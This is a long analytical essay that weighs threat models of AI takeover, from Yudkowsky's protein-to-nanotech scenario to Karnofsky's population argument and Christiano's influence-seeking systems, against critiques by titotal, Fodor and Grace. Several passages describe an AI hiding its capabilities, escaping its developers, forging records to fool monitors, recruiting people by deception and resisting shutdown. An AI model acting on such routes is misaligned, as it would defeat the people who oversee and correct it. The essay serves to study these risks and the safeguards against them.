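Some of these safeguards are weak or do not exist yet. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that governments could require all DNA synthesis laboratories to verify that they are not making anything known to be dangerous, and that a great effort to improve internet security could make it harder for an AI to hide code. Both proposals would deny the AI other people's resources, however intelligent it was.

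### Testing the DNA scenario

The five steps of the DNA scenario have fared very differently since 2008, and the first has become much more believable. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them. AI has also advanced on the further problem of designing a new protein for a given job. The National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a briefing packet for a pair of webinars, lists a *Nature* news feature on AI that designs custom proteins on demand. It also lists an article reporting that the first AI-designed drugs had fallen short in the clinic, so a successful design does not guarantee that a molecule will work as intended in the body.

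The second and third steps need no new technology. Laboratories already sold DNA by mail when Yudkowsky wrote, and con artists have persuaded people to do stranger things than mix the contents of vials.

Most of the uncertainty is in the fourth and fifth steps, which go from proteins to machines that build other machines, something nobody has done. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked briefly into a closely related idea, atomically precise manufacturing, and reported little consensus about whether, how or when anyone could develop it.

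In a later version of the scenario, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines. The computational physicist titotal (2023) examined the research behind this idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The phrase has no established scientific meaning, but titotal traced the idea to work on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which aims to build strong, diamond-like structures by using a tool to press atoms or molecules into place.

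The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the main attempt, the Nanofactory Collaboration, from the early 2000s. They planned to show that the method worked, use it to assemble complex structures, run it many times in parallel, and build a small factory that could make another factory. They aimed to finish the first three stages by 2023 and have factories on sale by 2030.

The collaboration did not complete the first stage. In one of its simulations, a tool had to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraw without pulling them off. The tool failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip. A later paper by the collaboration reported that the germanium tip worked reliably, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that two tools would tend to stick together if they met.

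Only one experimental team joined the project, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It abandoned diamond after ten months, mainly because the surface was so hard to image that the researchers could not have told whether they had put the atoms in the right place. The team moved to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. Its page *What is a Nanofactory?* still describes the nanofactory as "proposed".

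Molecular nanotechnology would take at least sixty years at the current rate of research, titotal guessed, if it ever arrived. AI could speed this up, but an accurate simulation can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks, and people have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. A robotic laboratory might remove some of these delays, but someone would have to build it first. An AI's attempt to develop the technology would therefore be slow and visible, and titotal thought people would have a very good chance of stopping it.

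### The replies to titotal

Some readers thought titotal had answered the wrong question. One objected that the post assessed what human researchers might soon achieve, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence. Titotal had limited the discussion of AI to roughly the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion. Titotal replied that the post was not an attempt to refute AI risk as a whole, and asked what could count as evidence against a proposed method if not the physical difficulties of carrying it out.

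Others doubted that diamond was essential. One took "diamondoid bacteria" as shorthand for combining the methods of biology and engineering, and another suggested that highly engineered bacteria could do the killing. The 2008 scenario starts with proteins and moves to stronger materials later, so the failure with diamond is good evidence that its fifth step would be hard, but weaker evidence about its fourth. titotal discussed biological machines more briefly and more hopefully, noting that researchers had folded DNA into useful shapes and used one such device against tumours in mice. But titotal did not see how a flexible biological machine would solve the problem of tools sticking together.

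Yudkowsky and Soares continue to defend nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they point to ribosomes as proof that molecular machines can build extraordinary things, including non-protein structures such as bone, which forms with the help of proteins. They treat what evolution has produced as only a lower bound on what is possible. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a LessWrong essay, takes the opposite side. It examines ways self-copying machines might improve on living cells and finds physical obstacles to them. For instance, a machine that needed a rare material could not easily multiply outdoors, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae.

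Ribosomes prove that machines that build machines are possible, but not that anyone could design a better one without many failures. The length of Yudkowsky's scenario depends on how many failures there are. The fastest laboratories he mentioned advertised delivery within 72 hours, so a week allows two orders. If the design needed twenty orders, one after another, deliveries alone would take two months, and the laboratory and the helper would have twenty chances to become suspicious. One of titotal's readers thought that a patient AI could accept months or even years of delay if it stayed hidden, though over several years other AIs might start competing with it.

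Readers also argued about how much a failed scenario should matter. One imagined Alice, who insists a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows the boilers are fine, she says it will hit a sandbar instead. She may be right, but this reader thought her listeners should trust her a little less. Another reader replied that the real worry was a saboteur, and that the boilers were only one example of what a saboteur might do. The first reader answered that if the ten clearest examples all failed, people should worry somewhat less about the saboteur too.

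The first reader was right in principle, but the size of the change depends on how likely people would be to find a working plan if one existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a route to takeover exists. If people would have had a one-in-five chance of finding it, their failure to do so should lower the estimate to about 44%. If they would have had a four-in-five chance, the estimate should fall to about 17%. Someone who believes human imagination is very limited can therefore give little weight to titotal's findings, but cannot also treat the DNA scenario as strong support. Yudkowsky and Soares have largely accepted this consequence. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they wrote that their case rests on the general arguments in the first part of their book, not on the details of the Sable story.

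### Which steps the scenarios share

If machines that build machines are impossible, the DNA scenario fails. Ord's scenario would lose one possible weapon but keep all its other routes, and Sable's would be largely unaffected because it relies on a disease. If ordinary hijacked computers are too weak to run a powerful AI, Ord's botnet cannot supply the billions of copies he imagined, but the DNA scenario needs only one running copy and a helper. Strict laboratory controls would obstruct the DNA and Sable scenarios, but Ord's AI could still steal money and manipulate political leaders.

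Other steps are common to all three. The system has to become far more capable than people expect, or hide how capable it already is. It has to get a message or a copy of itself past its developers, find people or equipment to act for it, and avoid a decisive response until it is too strong to stop. Listing more weapons the AI might use does not make these steps easier. If the chance of getting through them were one in four, the overall chance of success could not exceed one in four.

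The scenarios also begin with different resources. Yudkowsky and Ord say little about the computers their systems run on, and their accounts begin once the AI is already brilliant. Sable starts with 200,000 GPUs and no direct internet access. Because it works better on more machines, an escaped copy on a few rented computers would presumably be much less able than the original. The video version's makers portrayed Sable as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, to make it more like existing language models. They argued that a dangerous situation could arise without a breakthrough in design, but they still imagined a scaled-up model, so the video does not show that a system with only modest computing power could do the same.

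## The view that numbers and entrusted resources do much of the work

Sable's abilities depended on the 200,000 GPUs that Galvanic gave it. Several writers think AI systems could take over without being as brilliant as Sable, because people would keep giving them machines, money and authority. In their view, systems about as able as capable people could gain a decisive strategic advantage if there were enough of them and they ran enough of the world's business.

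### Karnofsky's population argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers. By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He left aside why AI systems might attack people and asked what would happen if they did so together. He agreed that an AI with Bostrom's superpowers would be dangerous, but thought the danger did not depend on them. He imagined a system that could do the intellectual work of a person with a computer and an internet connection, but not much more.

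The argument relies on the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing than using it. Developers train a model by running an enormous amount of text and other data through it and adjusting it as they go. The machines that do this have enough computing power to run a great many copies of the finished model afterwards.

Karnofsky estimated how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run, using a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing such a system might need. He assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that one copy would need 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. With the same amount of computing, whoever trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times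 the workforce of Intel or Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky thought the population of AI copies would then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could also research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. If each could earn as much as a well-paid scientist or programmer, they might soon have an economy as large as the human one. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who wanted to bring down civilisation and could act only through the internet.

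### The sum with 2026 figures

Karnofsky imagined a system built around 2036. He assumed a running cost one tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that figure to hers would have cut the population to 30 million. He pointed out that using all her central assumptions would have given a larger population than his.

*Counting AGIs* (2024) projects from past growth that the largest training run of 2026 would use about 9.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the figure he imagined. Running a model has also turned out to take less computation than he assumed. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. It put the speed of human thought at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens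 a second. At that pace, a copy of GPT-5 would use 0.8 to 5 trillion FLOP per second.

| | Karnofsky's assumptions | Figures for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training (FLOP) | 10<sup>30</sup> | About 10<sup>27</sup>, projected |
| Computing to run one copy at the speed of human thought (FLOP per second) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.8–5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Copies that could run for a year | About 300 million | 6–37 million |
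| The same, if copies use as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did on software work | No estimate | 0.2–11 million |

The last row allows for a model needing more tokens than a person to do the same job, as it may. Epoch AI drew on tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and estimated that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 30,000 tokens in that time. The results are rough, partly because they combine a projected 2026 training run with the compute needed to run a 2025 model.

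Epoch AI used another method, based on OpenAI's hardware and the number of messages its customers send, to estimate that the company could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an essay on a personal website, gives 6.8 million for the entire world. One of the essay's three methods is to calculate how many AI workers the industry's revenue could pay for. The similar totals do not confirm each other, because Epoch AI's figure is for OpenAI alone.

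A few million digital workers is therefore a more reasonable estimate for 2026 than a few hundred million. That is a small fraction of the world's workforce, and Epoch AI noted in October 2025 that AI systems could not yet do everything a human worker does, no matter how many copies ran. But numbers matter more when all the copies do the same kind of work. Epoch AI put the total staff of the leading AI companies at about 10,000, so even 400,000 digital workers would greatly outnumber those employees on any research task the systems could handle.

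There is also reason to expect the number to rise. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose calculations *Counting AGIs* reproduces, estimated that the machines that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten tokens a second. He assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and train on ten times as much data. Training would take a hundred times as much computing, but running a copy would take only ten times as much, so each generation could have ten times as many copies as the one before.

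People are building the machines without any prompting from AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. However, most of this computing power is already in use. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* offers a very rough guess that AI companies use 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. A company that used all its computing power to run AI workers would have to turn its customers away and stop developing new models.

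A large population may also help more with some tasks than others. If Bostrom was right that no number of hack writers can replace a great novelist, 300 million ordinary minds might be excellent at searching software for security flaws but no better than a small team at inventing a new kind of weapon. Copies of a single program may also share the same blind spots.

### How the population might survive a shutdown

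Karnofsky accepted that hostile AIs would be vulnerable if everyone knew their plans, because humans could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he called a headquarters, a property where they could safely run servers and factories.

He suggested several ways the AIs might get a headquarters. They might recruit people by deception, threats or genuine promises of good treatment later, and have them rent the buildings and servers. The headquarters would then officially belong to humans, so the authorities might not notice anything unusual. Or the AIs might exploit security flaws to take over a company's servers from within while appearing to work for it as usual. If they already operated enough drones and other military equipment, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

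In this account, the copies need only ordinary human skill to recruit, hack and deceive, since many people with ordinary skill have done these things. The difficult part is doing them on a large scale without being discovered. Karnofsky also assumed that AIs around the world would cooperate, including the ones people were using to defend themselves. Without this assumption, his reply to the objection that AIs controlled by different people would balance one another is much weaker.

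### Crucial capabilities and four scenarios

Kaj Sotala reached a similar conclusion by asking which abilities an AI would need. He used the term "crucial capabilities" for skills that would make a system dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else, and focused on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. This answers the objection that superintelligence is a confused idea since intelligence has many dimensions, because an AI would need to excel only in the dimensions that give it power over people.

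Bostrom thought a system with one superpower could use it to gain the others. Sotala's argument does not require this, since an AI that never learned to design machines or improve its own programming might still be skilled enough at manipulation to take control of an organisation that could do both.

He combined different kinds of ability with different ways of getting free in four example scenarios:

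| Scenario | Source of ability | Where the resources come from | When the AI turns on people | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Intelligence explosion | One AI escapes and gathers them in secret | At high ability | Decisive |
| The gradual takeover | Repeated upgrades to narrow systems | Companies, governments and individuals hand tasks over to many AIs | At high ability | Major |
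| The wars of the desperate AIs | Crucial capabilities | Many AIs escape and use what they can get | At low ability | Major |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Crucial capabilities | Google follows the advice of a single AI | At high ability | Decisive |

In Bostrom's classic takeover story, the AI gets almost everything through its own ability. The AI that advises Google is at the other extreme. Its recommendations make the company richer and more influential until society can no longer restrain it. The AI also writes hard-to-understand code that quietly sabotages other people's AI projects. It never has to escape or earn its own starting money, but it does have to give excellent advice for years, which probably takes more than ordinary human ability.

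The desperate AIs have neither great ability nor many resources, but they attack anyway because waiting is risky. Sotala imagined two AIs that could each win a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. Some might want only enough freedom to resist a more powerful AI later. In this scenario, society eventually contains them, but only after catastrophic damage. Sotala added that such a disaster could make cooperation and long-term planning harder, which could help cause another AI project to go even more badly wrong.

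Many AIs make all the decisions in the gradual takeover, yet Sotala classed their advantage as major rather than decisive, perhaps because no single AI dominates the others. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) nevertheless lists a gradual shift of power among four ways that AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. As AI businesses came to make up more of the economy, the incentive to develop more AI and to let it take control would grow. Sotala pointed out that the routes could overlap, since an AI that had become powerful this way might then find a way to make itself far more capable.

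The resources an AI starts with would also vary widely across the reasons Sotala gives for releasing one voluntarily. A company that wants profit or fears its competitors has to let the system use money and equipment every day to gain anything from it. Someone who frees an AI out of ethical conviction may give it little beyond its freedom. A terrorist could offer determined helpers but would have to hide from the police. He also distinguished two kinds of confidence: people may think an AI is too weak to do harm, or they may think its values are good. Misplaced confidence in its values is worse, because it gives people a reason to grant more authority to a very able system.

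### Christiano's gradual loss of control

Paul Christiano doubted that a single AI would take its creators by surprise and quickly gain a decisive advantage. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described a world that uses AI widely and loses control of it either with "a whimper" or with "a bang".

The gradual version starts from trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. It is much easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train it to persuade people than to help them work out what is true. As AI improves, the easily measured goals prevail over the others. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces create a false sense of security. People correct the worst failures until the systems become too complicated for them to understand unaided. A country that slows down falls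 behind its rivals economically and militarily. People get richer throughout, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In this scenario, people lose the ability to steer their society even though no AI has a decisive strategic advantage or needs to want power.

In Christiano's second version, some systems seek influence. Developers might select these systems unknowingly, because training favours good performance and a system that wants influence has a good reason to perform well. If developers then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed helpful and honest, appearing so would become the best way to gain influence. Influence-seeking systems would provide useful services and give sensible policy advice for as long as doing so brought them influence.

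The influence-seeking systems' incentives would change once people depended on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expected the breakdown to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail or stop cooperating, the disruption would push others into situations unlike those in their training, and frightened people would make matters worse. The influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably could not remove them. Even without a visible disaster, military leaders might one day find that their orders had no effect.

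Carl Shulman, a researcher who also advised Karnofsky on his essay, objected in a comment to readers who took this to be a story about persuasion. He argued that force is central to it. By that time every effective army would be robotic, he wrote, so even a united humanity could not fight back if the systems turned against people.

Christiano gave no evidence that influence-seeking systems will emerge, and he said he did not know how common they would be. His story also applies less well the faster AI improves, because people would have less time to spread AI through the economy. He expected events in that case to look more like the sudden takeover he doubted.

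### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a scenario that combines large numbers with very high ability. He first wrote of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in a 2024 essay about the benefits of AI, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) applies the same description to the dangers. Each system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and could do anything a person can do through a computer. The machines that trained it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

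He asked readers to imagine advising a government on national security when a country of 50 million such people appears around 2027. He wrote that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by military means or through influence, if it chose to. Its inhabitants would have no bodies, but they could take control of existing robots and design new ones. He added that people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

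The figure of 50 million is consistent with Amodei's other assumptions, since one million copies working at 50 times human speed would do the thinking of 50 million people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts the same amount for the end of 2027, when a leading company would need only 6% of its computing power for it. Both figures are predictions, and the conversion from speed to numbers works only for thinking. Amodei acknowledged that the response time of the physical world might hold the copies back.

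In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticised the essay for implicitly assuming that progress mostly stops once the geniuses arrive. If the geniuses went on to build something far more intelligent, Bostrom's argument would apply again, and their number would matter mainly because it determined how quickly they built it.

Amodei rejected the claim that AI systems will inevitably seek power, and thought people had good odds of overcoming the risks. His estimate of the country's chances therefore applies only if the AIs choose to be hostile, which he did not consider probable from first principles. Like Karnofsky, he described what a large population of AIs could do in much more detail than how people would respond.

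### What follows for the three starting positions

A sealed AI system could have many copies, because a single data centre might hold them all. The copies could divide up problems and check one another's work, but they would still share one narrow channel to the outside. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is more dangerous largely because his definition includes internet access and permission to give people instructions.

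An online AI system that had just escaped onto a few rented machines would start with a digital workforce closer in size to a small office than to a country. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI needed the equivalent of 480,000 H100 processors to run 7 million digital workers, so a million workers would take about 70,000. The estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of ten in either direction.

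Karnofsky did consider the case where people deliberately run few human-level AIs. A great deal of computing would then remain for one of them to seize or rent, a situation Shulman compared to dry tinder waiting for a spark. One AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies, recruit some people and start earning money to pay for more. But this relies on the same hacking, recruiting and earning as Ord's scenario. Under the population argument, computers would be very valuable to an online system, but the first ones would not be much easier to get.

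This view matters most for AI systems that people have entrusted with resources or authority. An AI that manages a company's accounts can use money without stealing it, and one that supervises staff can assign tasks without blackmailing anyone. Such a system can therefore be dangerous with less ability than the AI Bostrom describes. It must still be able to keep its owners' trust while working against them, and this may be the ability it can least do without.

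### Watching and withdrawing

People who entrust resources to an AI can monitor how it uses them and take them back. A company can check its AI's transactions, limit its spending, cancel its passwords or replace it with a competitor's product. The company's bank can freeze an account, and a data centre can cut off a customer. Unlike an online thief, who has to avoid being caught, an entrusted AI works all day in front of people who keep records of what it does. If it has to rely on these resources until it acts, a suspicious owner could end its attempt to gain a decisive advantage with an ordinary instruction.

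This safeguard depends first on noticing that something is wrong. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would forge the records, and Christiano argued that people or programs can suppress influence-seeking systems only while they understand more than those systems do. If AIs do the watching, they may be influence-seeking too. Christiano also thought that people who stopped every small failure early might never have a medium-sized one that persuaded them to take stronger precautions.

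Withdrawing an AI system also does more damage as people come to rely on it. A firm that uses AI for a tenth of its work can turn it off with only a brief disruption. If it has dismissed the employees who knew how to do that work, turning the system off may bankrupt it. A company could still accept that loss, but a government would have to consider hospitals, power supplies and food deliveries. Competition makes the decision harder, because whoever withdraws first suffers the losses while rivals keep the benefits.

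Owners can reduce these costs in advance by keeping trained staff, using systems from several suppliers and practising shutdowns. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of an advanced model if outside tests find unacceptable risks. Reversing a release would be much simpler in its first month than after an economy had spent ten years adapting to it.

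Military force is the most dangerous resource to entrust to AI systems without a reliable way to recover it, since people might need force to recover everything else. Amodei proposed that autonomous weapons, and any system that coordinates them, should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders. The machines would have to obey this rule in practice, because the generals in Christiano's scenario also had the legal authority to give orders.

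## The view that intelligence is only one source of power

People who put an AI in charge of a company or an army may give it enough power to make up for modest abilities. Several critics doubt the reverse, that a brilliant system starting with few resources would gain power through intelligence alone. Most of them accept that AI may outperform people at a great many tasks, but they dispute that a system that excelled at Bostrom's six tasks would therefore dominate the world.

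### Bigger brains and faster thinking

Bostrom thought that a slight change in the brain had made humans dominant. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) pointed out that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to have the same relation to people that people have to mice. Davis asked whether the relation might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not control them.

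Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, raised a similar doubt in an interview quoted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). He suggested that AI research might one day reach a limit because problems grow exponentially more complex, and that the same limit might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent. In that case, computers might become as smart as people and have quick access to more knowledge, but people might have that access too. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about advanced AI.

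*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a digital mind's advantages could be much larger than the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution could hardly have built brains that use light signals or transistors, so their absence in animals is weak evidence about what engineers could do with them.

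Davis responded to the point about speed by arguing that a slower machine can do everything one ten times as fast can, provided its owner waits ten times as long. MIRI replied that saving time is exactly the ability Bostrom was worried about. Davis's point holds for a fixed problem, such as proving a theorem, but in a conflict the slower side cannot wait, because the faster side is changing the situation. MIRI did accept that thinking speed might not be the main limit. If a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, the AI would have to get one built, which would make its progress easier for people to monitor and regulate.

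The evolution of brains gives neither side much support. Brains grew for a very long time with little effect on which species controlled the planet, and then a modest further change had an enormous effect. An increase in ability can apparently have almost no effect or a very large one, and we cannot tell from the fossil record which kind AI developers will produce next.

### Whether the six abilities come together

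Davis also objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single number that could go on rising, and that his case for a rapid takeoff depended on this. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, developed the complaint into a dilemma. Fodor found three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book:

- Breadth: being able to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can perform.
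- A single quantity: general mental power that one could measure on a scale, as IQ tests try to do.
- Planning skill: being good at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

Fodor then judged how likely various claims in Bostrom's argument would be under each meaning. Two of them concern the system's goals. The other two concern its power:

| Claim | Breadth | A single quantity | Planning skill |
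|---|---|---|---|
| The AI quickly becomes superintelligent | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| The AI gains all six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |

If intelligence is a single quantity, Bostrom's equation can apply, because the system's intelligence can rise in proportion to itself. But a machine could score very high on such a scale and still be useless at building AI or talking to people. Planning skill, for instance, would help with research and persuasion without being enough for either. If intelligence instead means a broad range of human abilities, it includes the skills behind all six superpowers, since people have them, but it is not a single number that could drive its own growth. Fodor concluded that Bostrom needed intelligence both to drive its own growth and to provide the superpowers, and could not get both from one meaning of the word.

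Müller and Cannon, whose paper Häggström (2021) discusses, also objected that the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI relies on general intelligence in one premise and a narrower, instrumental kind in another. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, thought that intelligence consists of many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He therefore could not see how one project would improve much faster than the rest of the world.

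Bostrom had partly anticipated the problem. As MIRI noted, he wrote in an endnote that one could represent a system's abilities as a profile with many dimensions. MIRI preferred the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which does not mention intelligence. Chalmers argues that people may be able to create systems that program better than they do, and that those systems may create still better programmers. If other reasoning abilities improve along with programming, they will improve rapidly too.

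One of Fodor's readers made the same point mathematically, observing that several abilities can reinforce one another just as a single ability can reinforce itself. A simple example shows how. Let P be a system's programming skill and S its social skill, and suppose that programming improves both:

dP/dt = aP

dS/dt = bP

Social skill grows exponentially here because programming skill does, even though social skill contributes nothing to its own growth. Suppose both start at 1, programming skill doubles every month, and the system is a tenth as good at improving its social skill as at improving its programming. After ten months, programming skill has risen about a thousandfold and social skill about a hundredfold. Many abilities can therefore grow rapidly without there being a single quantity called intelligence.

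Fodor answered that Bostrom had not made this argument, and that with dozens of abilities some might hold others back. Being good at chess, for example, might do little to help a system design chess programs. In the equations, b might be close to zero, perhaps because a system could learn to handle people only through long practice with them. Fodor is right that the equations do not guarantee anything, but another reader pointed out that a system better than people at every cognitive task would also be better at improving each ability. If intelligence consists of many abilities, then, a quick takeoff seems uncertain rather than "highly unlikely", and depends on how large a and b are.

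Fodor's table also overstates Bostrom's case on one point, because breadth gives a system the six skills but not the resources to turn them all into superpowers.

Recent AI systems have weakened part of Fodor's case. In 2018 Fodor thought that the history of AI, like human psychology, showed many separate mechanisms for particular tasks and few general ones. GPT-5 writes software, solves mathematical problems and discusses medicine and law, and it learned much of this from the same general training, so it is now harder to argue that each skill needs its own invention. Developers still train models specifically for valuable skills such as programming, so abilities need not improve at the same rate.

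### Inherited knowledge and equipment

A system might match the best human at every task and still have little power. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from the intelligence of the many people who lived between them, and from a society that lets him use what they made.

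Barak and Edelman made the same point about Newton and Archimedes in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). Newton lived later and had more discoveries to build on, but he was not necessarily cleverer. They wrote that the world economy has grown about ten-thousandfold since the scientific revolution, with no improvement in human brains.

Grace inferred that an AI twice as clever as anyone alive would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as good. She noted that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Expecting a slightly superhuman system to invent better weapons than a country can means expecting one mind to outdo a whole society.

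However, copies of an AI can work as a group, and they can read most of what people have written down. Grace accepted much of this. Her best guess was that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, which could leave them in a stronger position than the comparison of individuals suggests.

She also asked how much thinking AI systems would do in total, since a system slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while one equal to a million human civilisations probably could. That total has grown considerably since she wrote. Epoch AI's central estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI alone is seventy times the workforce she gave for the Manhattan Project, although the digital workers could not do all the same work. Her argument from numbers is therefore weaker than it was in 2022 against a large AI company's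 systems, but it is still strong against a system that has just escaped onto a few rented machines.

Some knowledge is not written down. Grace observed that people also learn by copying habits and working beside others, and that a factory contains know-how its owner may be unable to explain. An AI that ran the factory could learn some of this, but one that could only read the internet would miss much of it.

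Equipment is harder to copy than knowledge. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor's next article, argued that an AI would need energy, raw materials, factories, skilled staff, and lawyers to obtain permits. Better machines could speed up construction only once someone had built them, and building them would require machine tools and refined materials. Fodor thought this would take years or decades, and that the AI could not ignore the law until it was strong enough to defy governments.

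A reader replied that tiny self-copying machines might double in number every hundred seconds, extract uranium from the sea and produce a million nuclear missiles within days. By another reader's figures for the concentration of uranium in seawater and the amount a bomb needs, one bomb would take the uranium in nearly two cubic kilometres of water, and a million would take the uranium in about half the Mediterranean. That reader's own total was ten times higher because of an arithmetic error. The first reader then suggested that the AI could design deadly viruses and hold the world hostage. A virus uses its victims' cells to copy itself, so Fodor's objection is much weaker against it than against an arsenal of missiles, but an AI that could only threaten to kill people would still have to make them obey.

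### Trust and legal standing

Grace argued that a person's power also depends on whether other people employ them, listen to them and recognise their rights. An AI system may have no wages or property, and its owners may keep whatever it earns. A system with Bostrom's economic productivity superpower could therefore produce billions of dollars' worth of work and have nothing to spend. It might slip its own aims into the advertisements it writes, but Grace saw this as a much slower way to gain influence.

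She added that employers have a reason to avoid an AI whose values they cannot check, even if it behaves well. They may prefer a slightly less capable combination of people and simpler software that they can trust.

Grace found little sign that the cleverest people dominate human society. By the estimates she cited, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. She anticipated the objection that people are too similar for the comparison to be informative, and answered that in chess the gap between the best and worst players may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random.

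Grace distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even larger share of it later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain control even if their opponent starts with more of everything else. Bostrom's argument for a system that starts as mere software depends on the second claim, which Grace knew of no good reason to believe.

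The income figures are weak evidence about a superintelligence. They describe people who mostly earn a living within the law, who cannot copy themselves, and whose abilities fall within the human range. One of Grace's readers noted that intelligence might matter much more at the very top, where a few people hold a large share of the wealth. Legal standing matters less to a system that steals or works through a person with a bank account, although a system that steals must also contend with the police.

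Trust is harder to do without, but a system can earn it, as the corporate adviser in Sotala's example did. Grace's objections are therefore strongest against an online system that strangers have no reason to trust, and much weaker against an entrusted system, which can already use its owners' standing.

Grace also tested the general argument by applying it to corporations. A large company pursues goals, achieves things that no individual could, seeks influence and has aims that differ from most people's. People nevertheless keep companies more or less under control. If the argument does not show that corporations will destroy humanity, she reasoned, its proponents need to explain what makes AI different. One plausible difference is that a corporation consists of people, who must be recruited one at a time and can refuse orders, resign or report a crime. A company staffed by copies of one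 AI program would lack these restraints.

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) replies that many of Grace's points had already been answered in other work or don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. Grace discussed systems somewhat more capable than the best human. Developers have no obvious reason to stop there, and if they keep building stronger systems, one may eventually be able to overpower humanity however well people resist the early ones. This reply depends on AI improving faster than people's ability to control it. Making it also means giving up the claim that the first superhuman system could take over.

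### Limits on planning and persuasion

Some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. No player, however intelligent, can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. Grace suggested that forks are about 95% as good as they can be, and that an AI probably could not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. She expected more room for improvement where thinking time is the main constraint, where people use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic, and in contests where a player only has to be better than the opponent. She guessed that there is a lot of room overall, though she did not think this was obvious.

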